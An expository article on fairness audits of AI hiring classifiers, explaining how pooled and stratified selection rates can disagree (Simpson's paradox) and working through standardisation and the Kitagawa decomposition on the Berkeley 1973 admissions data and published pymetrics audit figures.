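# Fairness audits of AI classifiers when pooled and stratified results disagree

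## What a group fairness audit compares, and how the totals can reverse

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually two. For example, it may decide whether to recommend a job applicant or whether to flag a benefit claim as suspect. A fairness auditor checks whether the program's decisions differ between groups of people. A protected group consists of people who share a trait on which law and ethics forbid discrimination, such as sex, race, religion or age. Women and applicants over 55 are examples.

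The usual standard is group fairness, which *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) describes as the requirement that any two protected groups receive similar decisions on average. Group averages are much easier to measure than fairness to each individual, but they lose information. The textbook example is Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, where men had a higher admission rate overall, although most departments showed no such pattern. This discrepancy can occur in any table of decisions.

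### The audit table and its rates

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to recommend applicants for interview. The employer also gives every applicant a trial shift, whatever the classifier recommends, and so learns who can do the job. The counts below are invented.

| | Suitable, recommended | Suitable, not recommended | Unsuitable, recommended | Unsuitable, not recommended | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
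| Group A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Group B | 60 | 20 | 12 | 108 | 200 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Group A's is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and group B's is 72 out of 200, or 36%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so B's is 36/50 = 0.72. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that can prompt an investigation under employment discrimination law. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb that dates from 1978 guidelines and remains in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Auditors usually also test whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, require a z-statistic of at least 1.96 for the difference between the two rates; the 14-point gap in the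 invented table gives about 2.8. Their data come from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on short online games. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

Error rates compare the classifier's output with the truth about each person. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition or outcome whom the classifier flags. Here the condition is being suitable and the flag is a recommendation, so the rate is 20/100 = 20% for group A and 12/120 = 10% for group B. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier misses, which is 20/100 = 20% for A and 20/80 = 25% for B. Both differences disadvantage group B, because its suitable applicants are missed more often and its unsuitable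 applicants are recommended less often. In fraud detection, being flagged is bad for the person, so a high false positive rate would count as a burden on the group.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates are different requirements. If half of group A is suitable but only 40% of group B, a classifier with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups would recommend 50% of A and 44% of B. Buyl and De Bie point out that when suitability rates differ between groups, a classifier can meet both requirements only in trivial cases.

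An auditor can compute selection rates from the decisions alone, but error rates also require a trustworthy record of who really had the condition being predicted. Few employers learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Buyl and De Bie give the example of predictive policing, which often uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's arrest record is a biased measure of its conduct, and error rates computed from it are biased too.

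### A pooled rate is a weighted average

All the figures above are *pooled comparisons*: they compare the groups over all decisions together. Now suppose the employer has two departments, a warehouse and an office. Each department is a *stratum*, a subset of the decisions that share a value of some variable, and department is the *conditioning variable*, the variable whose values define the strata. The 172 recommendations could split like this:

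| | Group A: recommended / applied | Group B: recommended / applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 / 150 (60%) | 48 / 80 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Office | 10 / 50 (20%) | 24 / 120 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Total | 100 / 200 (50%) | 72 / 200 (36%) | 0.72 |

Neither department shows any gap, yet the total fails the four-fifths rule. The reason is an identity that holds for every table of this kind:

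*a group's pooled rate = the sum, over all strata, of (the share of that group's members in the stratum) × (that group's rate in the stratum)*

For group A this gives 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. For group B it gives 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 20% = 36%. The department rates are the same for both groups, but each group's average weights them by the share of its own applicants in each department. Group B's average is lower because most of its members applied to the office, which turns most people down.

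A small change to group B's numbers reverses the gap within departments instead of closing it. If the classifier recommends 52 of group B's 80 warehouse applicants (65%) and 30 of its 120 office applicants (25%), and group A's numbers stay the same, group B leads by five points in each department but still trails in the total, 41% to 50%. If group B's applicants had been divided between the departments in the same proportions as group A's, its overall rate would have been 55%.

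*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a reversal in real data, a Canadian case from the 1970s that the demographer Nathan Keyfitz studied. French-speaking families averaged more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The total reversed because families in both language groups were smaller in Quebec, and 85.3% of French-speaking families lived there, against 6.1% of English-speaking ones.

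The identity also shows when a reversal cannot happen. If both groups are spread over the strata in the same proportions, their weights are equal and the pooled gap is an average of the stratum gaps, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A reversal is also impossible, whatever the weights, if one group's lowest stratum rate is above the other group's highest, which an auditor can check at a glance. The reversed example doesn't meet this second condition. Group B leads in each department, but group A's warehouse rate of 60% is far above B's office rate of 25%, so different weights can reverse the pooled gap.

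These guarantees cover differences and ratios of rates, but not all of them carry over to the odds ratio, which many statistical packages report by default. For example, suppose two strata are the same size and each group is split evenly between them. The two groups' selection rates are 90% and 50% in one stratum, and 50% and 10% in the other. The odds ratio is 9 in each stratum, but the pooled rates are 70% and 30%, which give an odds ratio of about 5.4. The odds ratio drops even though both groups have the same mix of strata, so an auditor who uses odds ratios can see pooled and stratified results disagree for purely mathematical reasons.

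A group's pooled error rate is also a weighted average of its rates in each department, but with different weights. For the false positive rate, each department's weight is its share of the group's applicants without the condition, and for the false negative rate, it is the department's share of those with the condition. Two groups can therefore apply to the departments in equal proportions and still have different weights for their error rates.

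### Composition effects and cancellation

Totals can mislead in two quite different ways, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

A *composition effect* is the part of a pooled gap that arises because the groups are unevenly distributed over the strata. It occurs only when the groups' distributions differ and the strata have different recommendation rates. If both departments had recommended 40% of applicants, where people applied would not have affected the pooled rates. Composition can create or reverse a gap, as in the examples above, and it can also conceal one. Suppose 40% of group A applies to the warehouse, and the group's recommendation rates are 60% there and 20% in the office. In group B, 75% apply to the warehouse, and the rates are 46% and 6%. Both groups have an overall rate of 36%, although B's rate is 14 points lower in each department.

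*Cancellation* is the offsetting of opposite gaps in different strata, and it needs no difference in composition at all. Let each group send 100 applicants to each department:

| | Group A | Group B | Less selected group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Office | 20 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 0.50 (group A) |
| Total | 80 / 200 | 80 / 200 | 1.00 |

Both departments fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined result shows perfect parity. Bommasani and colleagues give an extreme case in which a system that recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses could show acceptable selection rates in aggregate. The strata can also be demographic groups. In a toy example from Buyl and De Bie, men and women receive positive decisions at the same average rate, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but darker-skinned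 women and lighter-skinned men receive them less often than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women.

An auditor can remove a composition effect by giving both groups the same weights, which reveals the concealed 14-point gap. Reweighting does not help with cancellation. The weights in the last table are already equal, and any reweighted total is still a single number in which a group's gain in one stratum can offset its loss in another. An auditor can detect cancellation only by looking at each stratum separately.

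Teng and Lin's *De-paradox Tree* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between "confounder imbalance" and "heterogeneous effects", but counts both as causes of Simpson's paradox. A narrower definition is more useful to an auditor. Under this definition, Simpson's paradox occurs only when a difference between groups in the pooled data disappears or reverses within every stratum. Opposite gaps alone cannot produce this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) also uses the narrower definition, and warns against confusing the paradox with effects that merely vary between subpopulations.

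Real audits rarely show as clear a pattern as the invented tables. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a hiring service run by the city of Barcelona, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's shortlisting rate for full-time jobs was 9.00%, compared with 11.87% for men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the rates were 12.12% for women and 11.74% for men. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs in the middle salary band and close to 1 in the lowest.

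The parity is in hires and the gaps are in shortlisting, an earlier stage, so the figures do not show that the lower bands offset the middle one. The salary bands also do not cover all the shortlisting data. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, but their rates in the three bands were 9.44%, 9.45% and 8.12%. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in all its parts, so some vacancies with higher shortlisting rates must lie outside the bands. The large gap in the middle band is still a finding, but an auditor who wants to show that a total hides something has to split that same total, using the same stage and the same records.

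### Two correct tables

According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013), Karl Pearson and his co-authors described a version of the paradox in 1899, and Udny Yule described another in 1903. In both versions, an association in the pooled data disappears within the subgroups, as in the first pair of departments above. Cohen and Nagel noted a full reversal in 1934. The subject became associated with Edward Simpson's name through his 1951 paper, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972.

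The arithmetic is right in both the pooled and the split tables, so they don't contradict each other. Simpson saw that the sensible reading sometimes came from one and sometimes from the other. In his medical example, half the patients recovered whether or not they were treated, but treatment was associated with better recovery among both men and women, and he trusted the split tables. In another example, about a deck of cards, he trusted the pooled one. Lindley and Novick made the point clearer in 1981 by attaching two stories to identical numbers. The split tables gave the right answer when the third variable was a patient's sex, but the pooled table did when it was the height of a plant, which the "treatment" itself affected.

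So which table to use depends on the question. Overall, members of group B are recommended less often than members of group A (36% against 50%), but among warehouse applicants, group B's chance is no worse than group A's. An audit may need either comparison, or both.

Whether the pooled or the stratified result is the right one to use depends partly on how the conditioning variable came to differ between the groups. A *confounder* influences the decision and is associated with group membership without being caused by it. Group membership influences a *mediator*, which in turn influences the decision. Year of application would be a confounder if group B happened to apply mostly in a year with few vacancies. Department would be a mediator if recruiters steered group B towards the office. The counts can be identical in the two situations, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by running a statistical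 test on the counts.

That fixes a sensible order of work:

1. Compute the pooled and the stratified rates from the same decisions, with the counts beside them.
2. Find out why they differ: how much is composition, and whether opposite gaps cancel.
3. Settle the unit of the audit, which may be a single position, an employer or everything a vendor's system decides.
4. Repeat the comparison for error rates where trustworthy outcome data exist.
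5. Establish the causal role of the conditioning variable, and only then judge whether it may excuse a gap.
6. Test the strata, with allowance for small numbers and repeated tests, and publish both tables.

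## Separating differences in selection from differences in where people apply

A pooled gap can come from the decisions within each stratum, from differences in how the groups are distributed across strata, or from both. Two standard calculations, direct standardisation and the Kitagawa decomposition, separate these sources using only the counts in an audit table. The best-known data for practising them are the University of California, Berkeley's graduate admissions for autumn 1973. People made those decisions, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier's.

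### The 1975 analysis

Berkeley decided on 12,763 applications to 101 departments and programmes that autumn. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). The impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) investigated the gap in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. They defined "bias" as an association between sex and admission too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" as a decision influenced by sex when sex was irrelevant to the applicant's qualifications.

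"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" deliberately begins with the calculation its authors expected a naive investigator to make. If the campus as a whole had admitted men and women at the same rate, about 1,771 women would have got in. The actual number was 277 lower, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance.

In the pooled data, 277 fewer women were admitted than expected. In 16 departments no woman had applied or nobody had been turned away, which left 85 to examine as possible sources of this shortfall. Four of these had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of only 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

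The mistake was to assume that men and women apply to the same departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Departments with a higher proportion of women among their applicants tended to admit a smaller share of applicants overall. Across the 85 departments, the weighted correlation between the male share of applicants and the admission rate was 0.56. Among the 17 largest, which received two-thirds of the applications, it was 0.65.

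Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit. If a department admitted half of all its applicants and 100 women applied, they expected it to admit 50 women. These expected numbers added up to 1,432.9 across the campus, but the departments admitted 1,493 women, about 60 more. A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, according to a Mantel-Haenszel-type test, which combines evidence across strata. The same calculation for the four previous years gave differences between −4 and +25, none of them significant.

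The corrected result showed a small bias in favour of women, and only in 1973. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole" and that the pooled gap arose from screening at earlier stages of education.

### The six largest departments

The 1975 article doesn't print the figures for each department. Most later work uses a table for the six largest departments, labelled A to F. The table comes with the statistical programming language R and is described in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Its origin is unclear, according to the manual page for a related dataset, LSTbook's *UCB_applicants* (2025). It covers 4,526 applications, just over a third of the campus total.

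| Department | Men: admitted / applied | Women: admitted / applied | Men's rate minus women's, in points | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 / 825 (62.1%) | 89 / 108 (82.4%) | −20.3 | 30.7% | 5.9% |
| B | 353 / 560 (63.0%) | 17 / 25 (68.0%) | −5.0 | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| C | 120 / 325 (36.9%) | 202 / 593 (34.1%) | +2.9 | 12.1% | 32.3% |
| D | 138 / 417 (33.1%) | 131 / 375 (34.9%) | −1.8 | 15.5% | 20.4% |
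| E | 53 / 191 (27.7%) | 94 / 393 (23.9%) | +3.8 | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| F | 22 / 373 (5.9%) | 24 / 341 (7.0%) | −1.1 | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Total | 1,198 / 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 / 1,835 (30.4%) | +14.2 | 100% | 100% |

When the six departments are pooled, men's selection rate is 14.2 percentage points higher than women's, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.68. Within departments, women have the higher rate in four and men in two, C and E. A strict case of Simpson's paradox would require women to lead in all six, but this one comes close because men's leads in C and E are small enough to be due to chance.

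The last two columns show where the total comes from. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and none of the others admitted more than about 35%. A and B received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's.

### Direct standardisation

*Direct standardisation* keeps each group's own rate in each stratum but gives both groups the same mix of strata:

*a group's standardised rate = the sum, over all strata, of (the stratum's share of the common mix) × (that group's rate in the stratum)*

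This is the weighted average behind every pooled rate, except that the weights no longer differ between the groups. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a textbook treatment of the case, take all the applicants together as the common mix. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add the men and women who applied to each department. The totals for A to F are 933, 585, 918, 792, 584 and 714, or 4,526 altogether.
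2. Multiply each department's total by its admission rate for men. Department A gives 933 × 62.1% = 579, and the six products add up to about 1,753. With the women's rates, department A gives 933 × 82.4% = 769, and the six add up to about 1,946.
3. Divide by 4,526. The standardised rates are 38.7% for men and 43.0% for women.

With the same mix of departments, then, men go from leading by 14.2 points to trailing by 4.3.

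Both standardised rates are hypothetical. They assume that every department would keep its admission rates if people applied to different departments, but a department with a fixed number of places would have to admit a smaller share of applicants if more applied. The rates are a fair way to compare how the departments treated men and women, but they don't predict how many women Berkeley would have admitted if more of them had chosen department A.

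### The Kitagawa decomposition

An auditor often has to say how many points of the original gap came from each source. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out in modern notation. It splits the pooled gap into two components:

*rate component = the sum, over all strata, of (the average of the two groups' shares) × (the difference between their rates)*

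*composition component = the sum, over all strata, of (the average of the two groups' rates) × (the difference between their shares)*

The part of the pooled gap due to selection and the part due to where people apply always add up to the whole gap. Let *s* be the share of a group's applications that fall in a stratum and *r* the group's selection rate there, with *m* for men and *w* for women. The stratum contributes *s*ₘ*r*ₘ − *s*𝓌*r*𝓌 to the gap, which equals ½(*s*ₘ + *s*𝓌)(*r*ₘ − *r*𝓌) + ½(*r*ₘ + *r*𝓌)(*s*ₘ − *s*𝓌). The first term is the part due to selection, and the second is the part due to where people apply.

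Department A received 30.7% of men's applications and 5.9% of women's, an average of 18.3%. Its admission rate was 20.3 points lower for men than for women, so it contributes 0.183 × −20.3 = −3.7 points to the rate component. Its two admission rates average 72.2%, and its share of applications was 24.8 points higher among men, so it contributes 0.722 × 24.8 = 17.9 points to the composition component. The table gives both contributions for every department, calculated from unrounded figures.

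| Department | Average share | Difference in rates | Rate component | Average rate | Difference in shares | Composition component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.3% | −20.3 | −3.72 | 72.2% | +24.8 | +17.89 |
| B | 11.1% | −5.0 | −0.55 | 65.5% | +19.4 | +12.74 |
| C | 22.2% | +2.9 | +0.63 | 35.5% | −20.2 | −7.18 |
| D | 18.0% | −1.8 | −0.33 | 34.0% | −4.9 | −1.68 |
| E | 14.3% | +3.8 | +0.55 | 25.8% | −14.3 | −3.70 |
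| F | 16.2% | −1.1 | −0.18 | 6.5% | −4.7 | −0.31 |
| Total | | | −3.6 | | | +17.8 |

Composition accounts for +17.8 points of the 14.2-point gap and the departments' own rates for −3.6. (Starting from percentages rounded to whole numbers gives +17.7 and −3.5.) These figures are best reported in points, because saying that composition accounts for 125% of the gap is arithmetically correct but would confuse most readers.

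The total of the composition column is correct, but its separate lines are easy to misread. Department F's line is negative, even though F widened the gap: it rejected more than 90% of its applicants, and women's greater tendency to apply there lowered their overall rate. The sign is misleading because a larger share for one department means a smaller share for others, which a single line doesn't take into account. Subtracting the overall admission rate, 38.8%, from each average rate before multiplying fixes this. The total stays the same, because the differences in shares add up to zero, and the lines for A to F become +8.3, +5.2, +0.7, +0.2, +1.9 and +1.5. Every department now widens the gap, and A and B account for 13.5 of the 17.8 points. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (Teuscher, 2021) derives a similar formula for a different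 measure of association, in which all six departments also contribute in the same direction.

Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only rates and proportions, so an auditor can use it when an employer or vendor will not release individual records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors, such as department and year of application. The manual also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in the population's racial composition may explain little of the difference in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, the choice of department could greatly affect every applicant's chances and still contribute nothing to the gap between men and women if both applied to the departments in the same proportions.

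### How the answer depends on the reference mix

The data don't determine which mix of departments to use for both sexes, and the choice changes how the gap is split. The parts in each row below add up to the same 14.2-point gap, apart from rounding.

| Mix given to both sexes | Men's rate | Women's rate | Due to department rates | Due to composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's own | 30.2% | 30.4% | −0.1 | +14.3 |
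| Weights implied by the 1975 method | 31.6% | 33.4% | −1.8 | +16.0 |
| Average of the two sexes' mixes (Kitagawa) | 37.4% | 41.0% | −3.6 | +17.8 |
| All applicants together | 38.7% | 43.0% | −4.3 | +18.4 |
| Men's own | 44.5% | 51.6% | −7.1 | +21.3 |

The second row applies the method of Bickel and colleagues to the six departments. Their calculation in effect weights each department by its number of male applicants times its number of female applicants, divided by its total applicants, so a department with few applicants of one sex gets little weight. The six departments admitted 557 women, about 15 more than the 541.6 expected under this method.

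Women come out ahead in every row, by between almost nothing and seven points. Their lead is largest in departments where few women applied, so the overall lead grows as the mix of applications moves towards the men's. Kitagawa also devised a three-component version that shows this interaction separately. With women as the baseline, composition contributes +21.3 points, department rates −0.1 and the interaction −7.0. The two-component version splits the interaction equally between composition and department rates.

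An auditor can use each mix to answer a slightly different question. The women's mix shows that if each department had admitted the women who applied at its rate for men, 555 would have got in instead of 557. For a complaint that departments treated female applicants worse than men, this is the most direct comparison. The men's mix shows that 1,389 men would have got in at the women's rates, instead of 1,198. But more than half of the men, 1,385, applied to A and B, and the estimate for them depends on how those departments treated 133 women. If B had admitted one more woman, the women's rate in the last row would have gone up by 0.8 points.

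The mix of all applicants is easy to explain, but it is closer to the larger group's mix, and men were 59% of applicants to the six departments. If more women had applied with the same preferences, the standardised gap would have shrunk even if no department had changed its admission rates. Kitagawa's average gives the men's and women's mixes equal weight, however many of each apply, so it's a reasonable default for a general audit.

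An auditor should choose the reference mix before seeing the results and state it in the published audit, alongside the figures for each group's own mix. Audits of the same system in successive years should use the same reference mix. Otherwise, the gap may change only because the weights changed.

### How far department A drives the reversal

Women's lead depends heavily on Department A, which admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. The impact ratio for men there is 0.75, the only one in the six departments that fails the four-fifths rule. The difference in A is larger than the pooled difference and has a z-statistic of about 4.2, contrary to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), which describes the differences within departments as smaller and insignificant. Teuscher tested the departments separately and found a significant disadvantage for men in A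 and no significant difference in the other five. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a work on EU non-discrimination law and AI, compares women's share of the admitted with their share of the rejected. It also finds the largest difference in A, where women were 15% of those admitted and 6% of those rejected.

The 20-point difference in A is weighted by A's share of the chosen mix. It contributes 6.2 of the 7.1 points by which women lead under the men's mix, and 4.2 of the 4.3 points under the mix of all applicants. Under the women's mix, it contributes 1.2 points but women lead by only 0.1, so men are ahead in the rest combined.

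Leaving A out shows how much of the story remains:

- The pooled rates become 36.8% for men and 27.1% for women, a gap of 9.7 points.
- Standardised to all the remaining applicants, the rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women.
- In the Kitagawa decomposition, composition accounts for the whole 9.7 points and department rates for practically none.
- Women lead by 1.2 points under the men's mix, and men lead by 1.2 points under the women's mix.

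Without department A, the composition effect therefore remains but the reversal disappears. Among the six departments, A admitted women at a markedly higher rate and the other five show no consistent difference. This description is more accurate for these departments than Freedman and colleagues' statement that any bias, on the whole, ran against men. The corrected surplus for the whole campus was also fairly concentrated, since the ten departments with significant differences had a net surplus of 38 women out of a total of 60.

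An auditor should repeat any standardised comparison, leaving out a different large stratum each time. If leaving one out changes the conclusion, that stratum's result is a separate finding, and the average gives little information about the other strata.

### What a near-zero average can hide

Standardisation removes the composition effect, but the result is still an average over the strata, so opposite gaps can cancel. Bickel and colleagues recognised this limit of their own method and illustrated it with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". In their example of cancellation, machismatics admits 250 of 400 men and 50 of 200 women, while social warfare admits none of 150 men and 200 of 450 women. Machismatics admits 50 fewer women than expected and social warfare 50 more, so the corrected surplus is zero, even though the first strongly favours men and the second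 admits only women.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about averages weighted by one sex's mix of applications, which are common in causal analyses of fairness.

Changing the mix can reveal that the strata have gaps in both directions, because a weighted average can change sign only if they do. In the invented example, men lead by 15 points under the men's mix and women lead by 19 under the women's. An unchanged sign doesn't show that all the gaps run the same way. Berkeley's six departments have gaps in both directions, yet women lead under all five mixes above.

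It also helps to average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an ordinary average. For departments B to F, weighted by their shares of all applicants, the ordinary average is 0.1 percentage points in women's favour, while the average size is 2.8 points. Small random differences can't cancel in the second figure, so it is above zero even when every department treats men and women equally. Teuscher found no significant gap in these five departments, so chance may well account for the 2.8 points. The auditor still has to look at each department's rates.

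### Locating a gap is not justifying it

The decomposition helps an auditor decide where to look, but not whether either component is acceptable. If the six departments were job categories and a classifier had made the decisions, the composition component of 17.8 points would be a reason to examine job advertising, recruiters who steer people towards particular jobs, and the number of vacancies in each category. The −3.6 points would be a reason to examine how the classifier scores applicants, especially in category A.

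A composition effect has two parts, and each may have an unfair cause. One is that the groups apply to different places. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) discusses this passage and argues that the outcome can be unfair because of what shapes the choice of department, even if the admissions decisions were unbiased. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, likewise asks why women applied to the more competitive departments.

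The other factor is that some departments are harder to enter. At Berkeley, these tended to require less mathematics. Bickel and colleagues suggested that students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students, and that these fields also drew applicants who lacked the mathematics for other subjects. A university can influence how many places each field has, just as an employer decides how many vacancies to open.

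The rate component is no more conclusive. Bickel and colleagues assumed in their 1975 analysis that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified, and they had no data to check this. The women who applied to department A may have been better qualified than the men, or the department may have preferred women. The counts fit both explanations. Bickel and colleagues thought the committees in most of the departments that favoured women were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of women in the field. A drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men, probably caused the shortfall of women in one department. A table of admissions shows none of this. Bhadane and colleagues allow for unmeasured influences on both the choice of department and admission, as the statistician William Kruskal had urged in his objection to the 1975 analysis.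 They conclude that the six-department data cannot settle whether the decisions were fair.

The usual labels, "explained" for the composition part and "unexplained" for the rest, can obscure this. Economists use them for the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a linear regression method. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same results as Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no and the strata are categories. In 1973 Oaxaca used the unexplained part to estimate discrimination against female workers. In an audit, "explained" sounds like "excused", so "due to composition" and "due to rates within departments" are safer labels. They describe only what the arithmetic supports.

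## Choosing the unit of audit: one position, one employer or one vendor

Berkeley's departments all belonged to one university, which was responsible for every admission decision. Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor sells a classifier to many employers. The vendor builds the models, each employer chooses which jobs to use them for, and hiring managers decide how far to follow the recommendations. An auditor can total the decisions for one position, one employer or all of the vendor's clients, and a gap that is obvious for one position may be hard to see across all clients.

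In this invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two employers with two jobs each, and 200 members of each group apply for every job.

| | Group A: recommended / applied | Group B: recommended / applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X, driver | 120 / 200 (60%) | 120 / 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Employer X, clerk | 100 / 200 (50%) | 60 / 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer X, total | 220 / 400 (55%) | 180 / 400 (45%) | 0.82 |
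| Employer Y, analyst | 80 / 200 (40%) | 80 / 200 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employer Y, packer | 140 / 200 (70%) | 140 / 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Employer Y, total | 220 / 400 (55%) | 220 / 400 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Vendor total | 440 / 800 (55%) | 400 / 800 (50%) | 0.91 |

The clerk job is far below the four-fifths line, but employer X passes overall and the vendor passes comfortably. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then to 5 because the total takes in more jobs that have no gap. Both groups apply for the jobs in the same proportions, so there is no composition effect, and no job favours group B, so no opposite gap offsets the one for clerks. The vendor could reduce the gap further by signing up new clients, without changing how it screens clerks.

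### What the pymetrics records show

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from pymetrics, the vendor that uses online games to score applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The researchers counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended.

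Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for all applications together and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. The new data also show no such difference. The pooled rates are 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic or Latino applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, so no group's impact ratio is below 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A position showed adverse impact on a group if the group's results there failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so they used a stricter threshold for the main results to correct for this.

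| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

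Of the 1,746 positions, 772 were tested for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 82 of those 772 (10.6%) showed it. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of those 82 positions. Among Asian applicants, 18.5% applied to at least one of the 47 positions that adversely affected them.

If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, the models would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

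The pooled gap between Black and White applicants is 5.8 points. Over roughly 154,600 Black applications, that amounts to a shortfall of about 9,000 recommendations, which is smaller than the shortfall in the 82 positions alone. One reason is that the pooled calculation compares Black applicants with White applicants, while the position-level calculation compares them with whichever group did best in each position. Black applicants may also have done better than White applicants in some other positions, or applied more often to positions with high recommendation rates. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

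The 82 positions received an average of 488 Black applications each, while the other positions tested received at most 166. A real gap is easier to detect when more people apply, so the test may have missed gaps in some positions with fewer applicants. The share of positions that treat Black applicants worse may therefore be higher than the 10.6% that demonstrably fail.

Missing data add to the uncertainty, since 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their counts too low, because the counts leave out affected applicants and positions with too little data to test. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race do better or worse than those who don't.

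Sex alone made much less difference. Women faced adverse impact in 17 positions (1.75% of those tested) and men in one. But 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because each group is compared with the most selected group, whose selection rate is at least as high when each race is divided by sex.

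### Why one table gives 0.84 and the pooled rates give 0.90

Bommasani and colleagues also report an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants, but the ratio calculated from the pooled rates printed beside it is 0.90. Both figures are above 0.8, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

The aggregate impact ratios in the table seem to be averages of the ratios in each position. White applicants have the highest pooled rate, so their ratio would be 1 if it came from the pooled rates, but the table gives 0.962. A caption also describes the aggregate figures as a "microaverage across positions". White applicants were not the most selected group in every position, so their average is below 1.

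As a rough check, the ratios for Black applicants in the next table average 0.843, with each occupation weighted by its number of positions. This is close to 0.839, and we would expect the small difference if positions with more applications counted for more.

An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of pooled rates. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The classifier recommends 60% of A and 40% of B for the first job, and the reverse for the second. The pooled rates are both 50%, so the ratio is 1. But each group has a ratio of 1 in one job and 0.67 in the other, so both average 0.83.

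Chance also lowers the average. In a position with few applicants, some group will come out ahead by luck even if the model treats everyone alike, and every other group's ratio will then be below 1. The 0.839 therefore shouldn't be compared with the four-fifths threshold like an ordinary impact ratio. Dividing it by White applicants' 0.962 compares the two groups more fairly and gives 0.87, which is much closer to 0.90.

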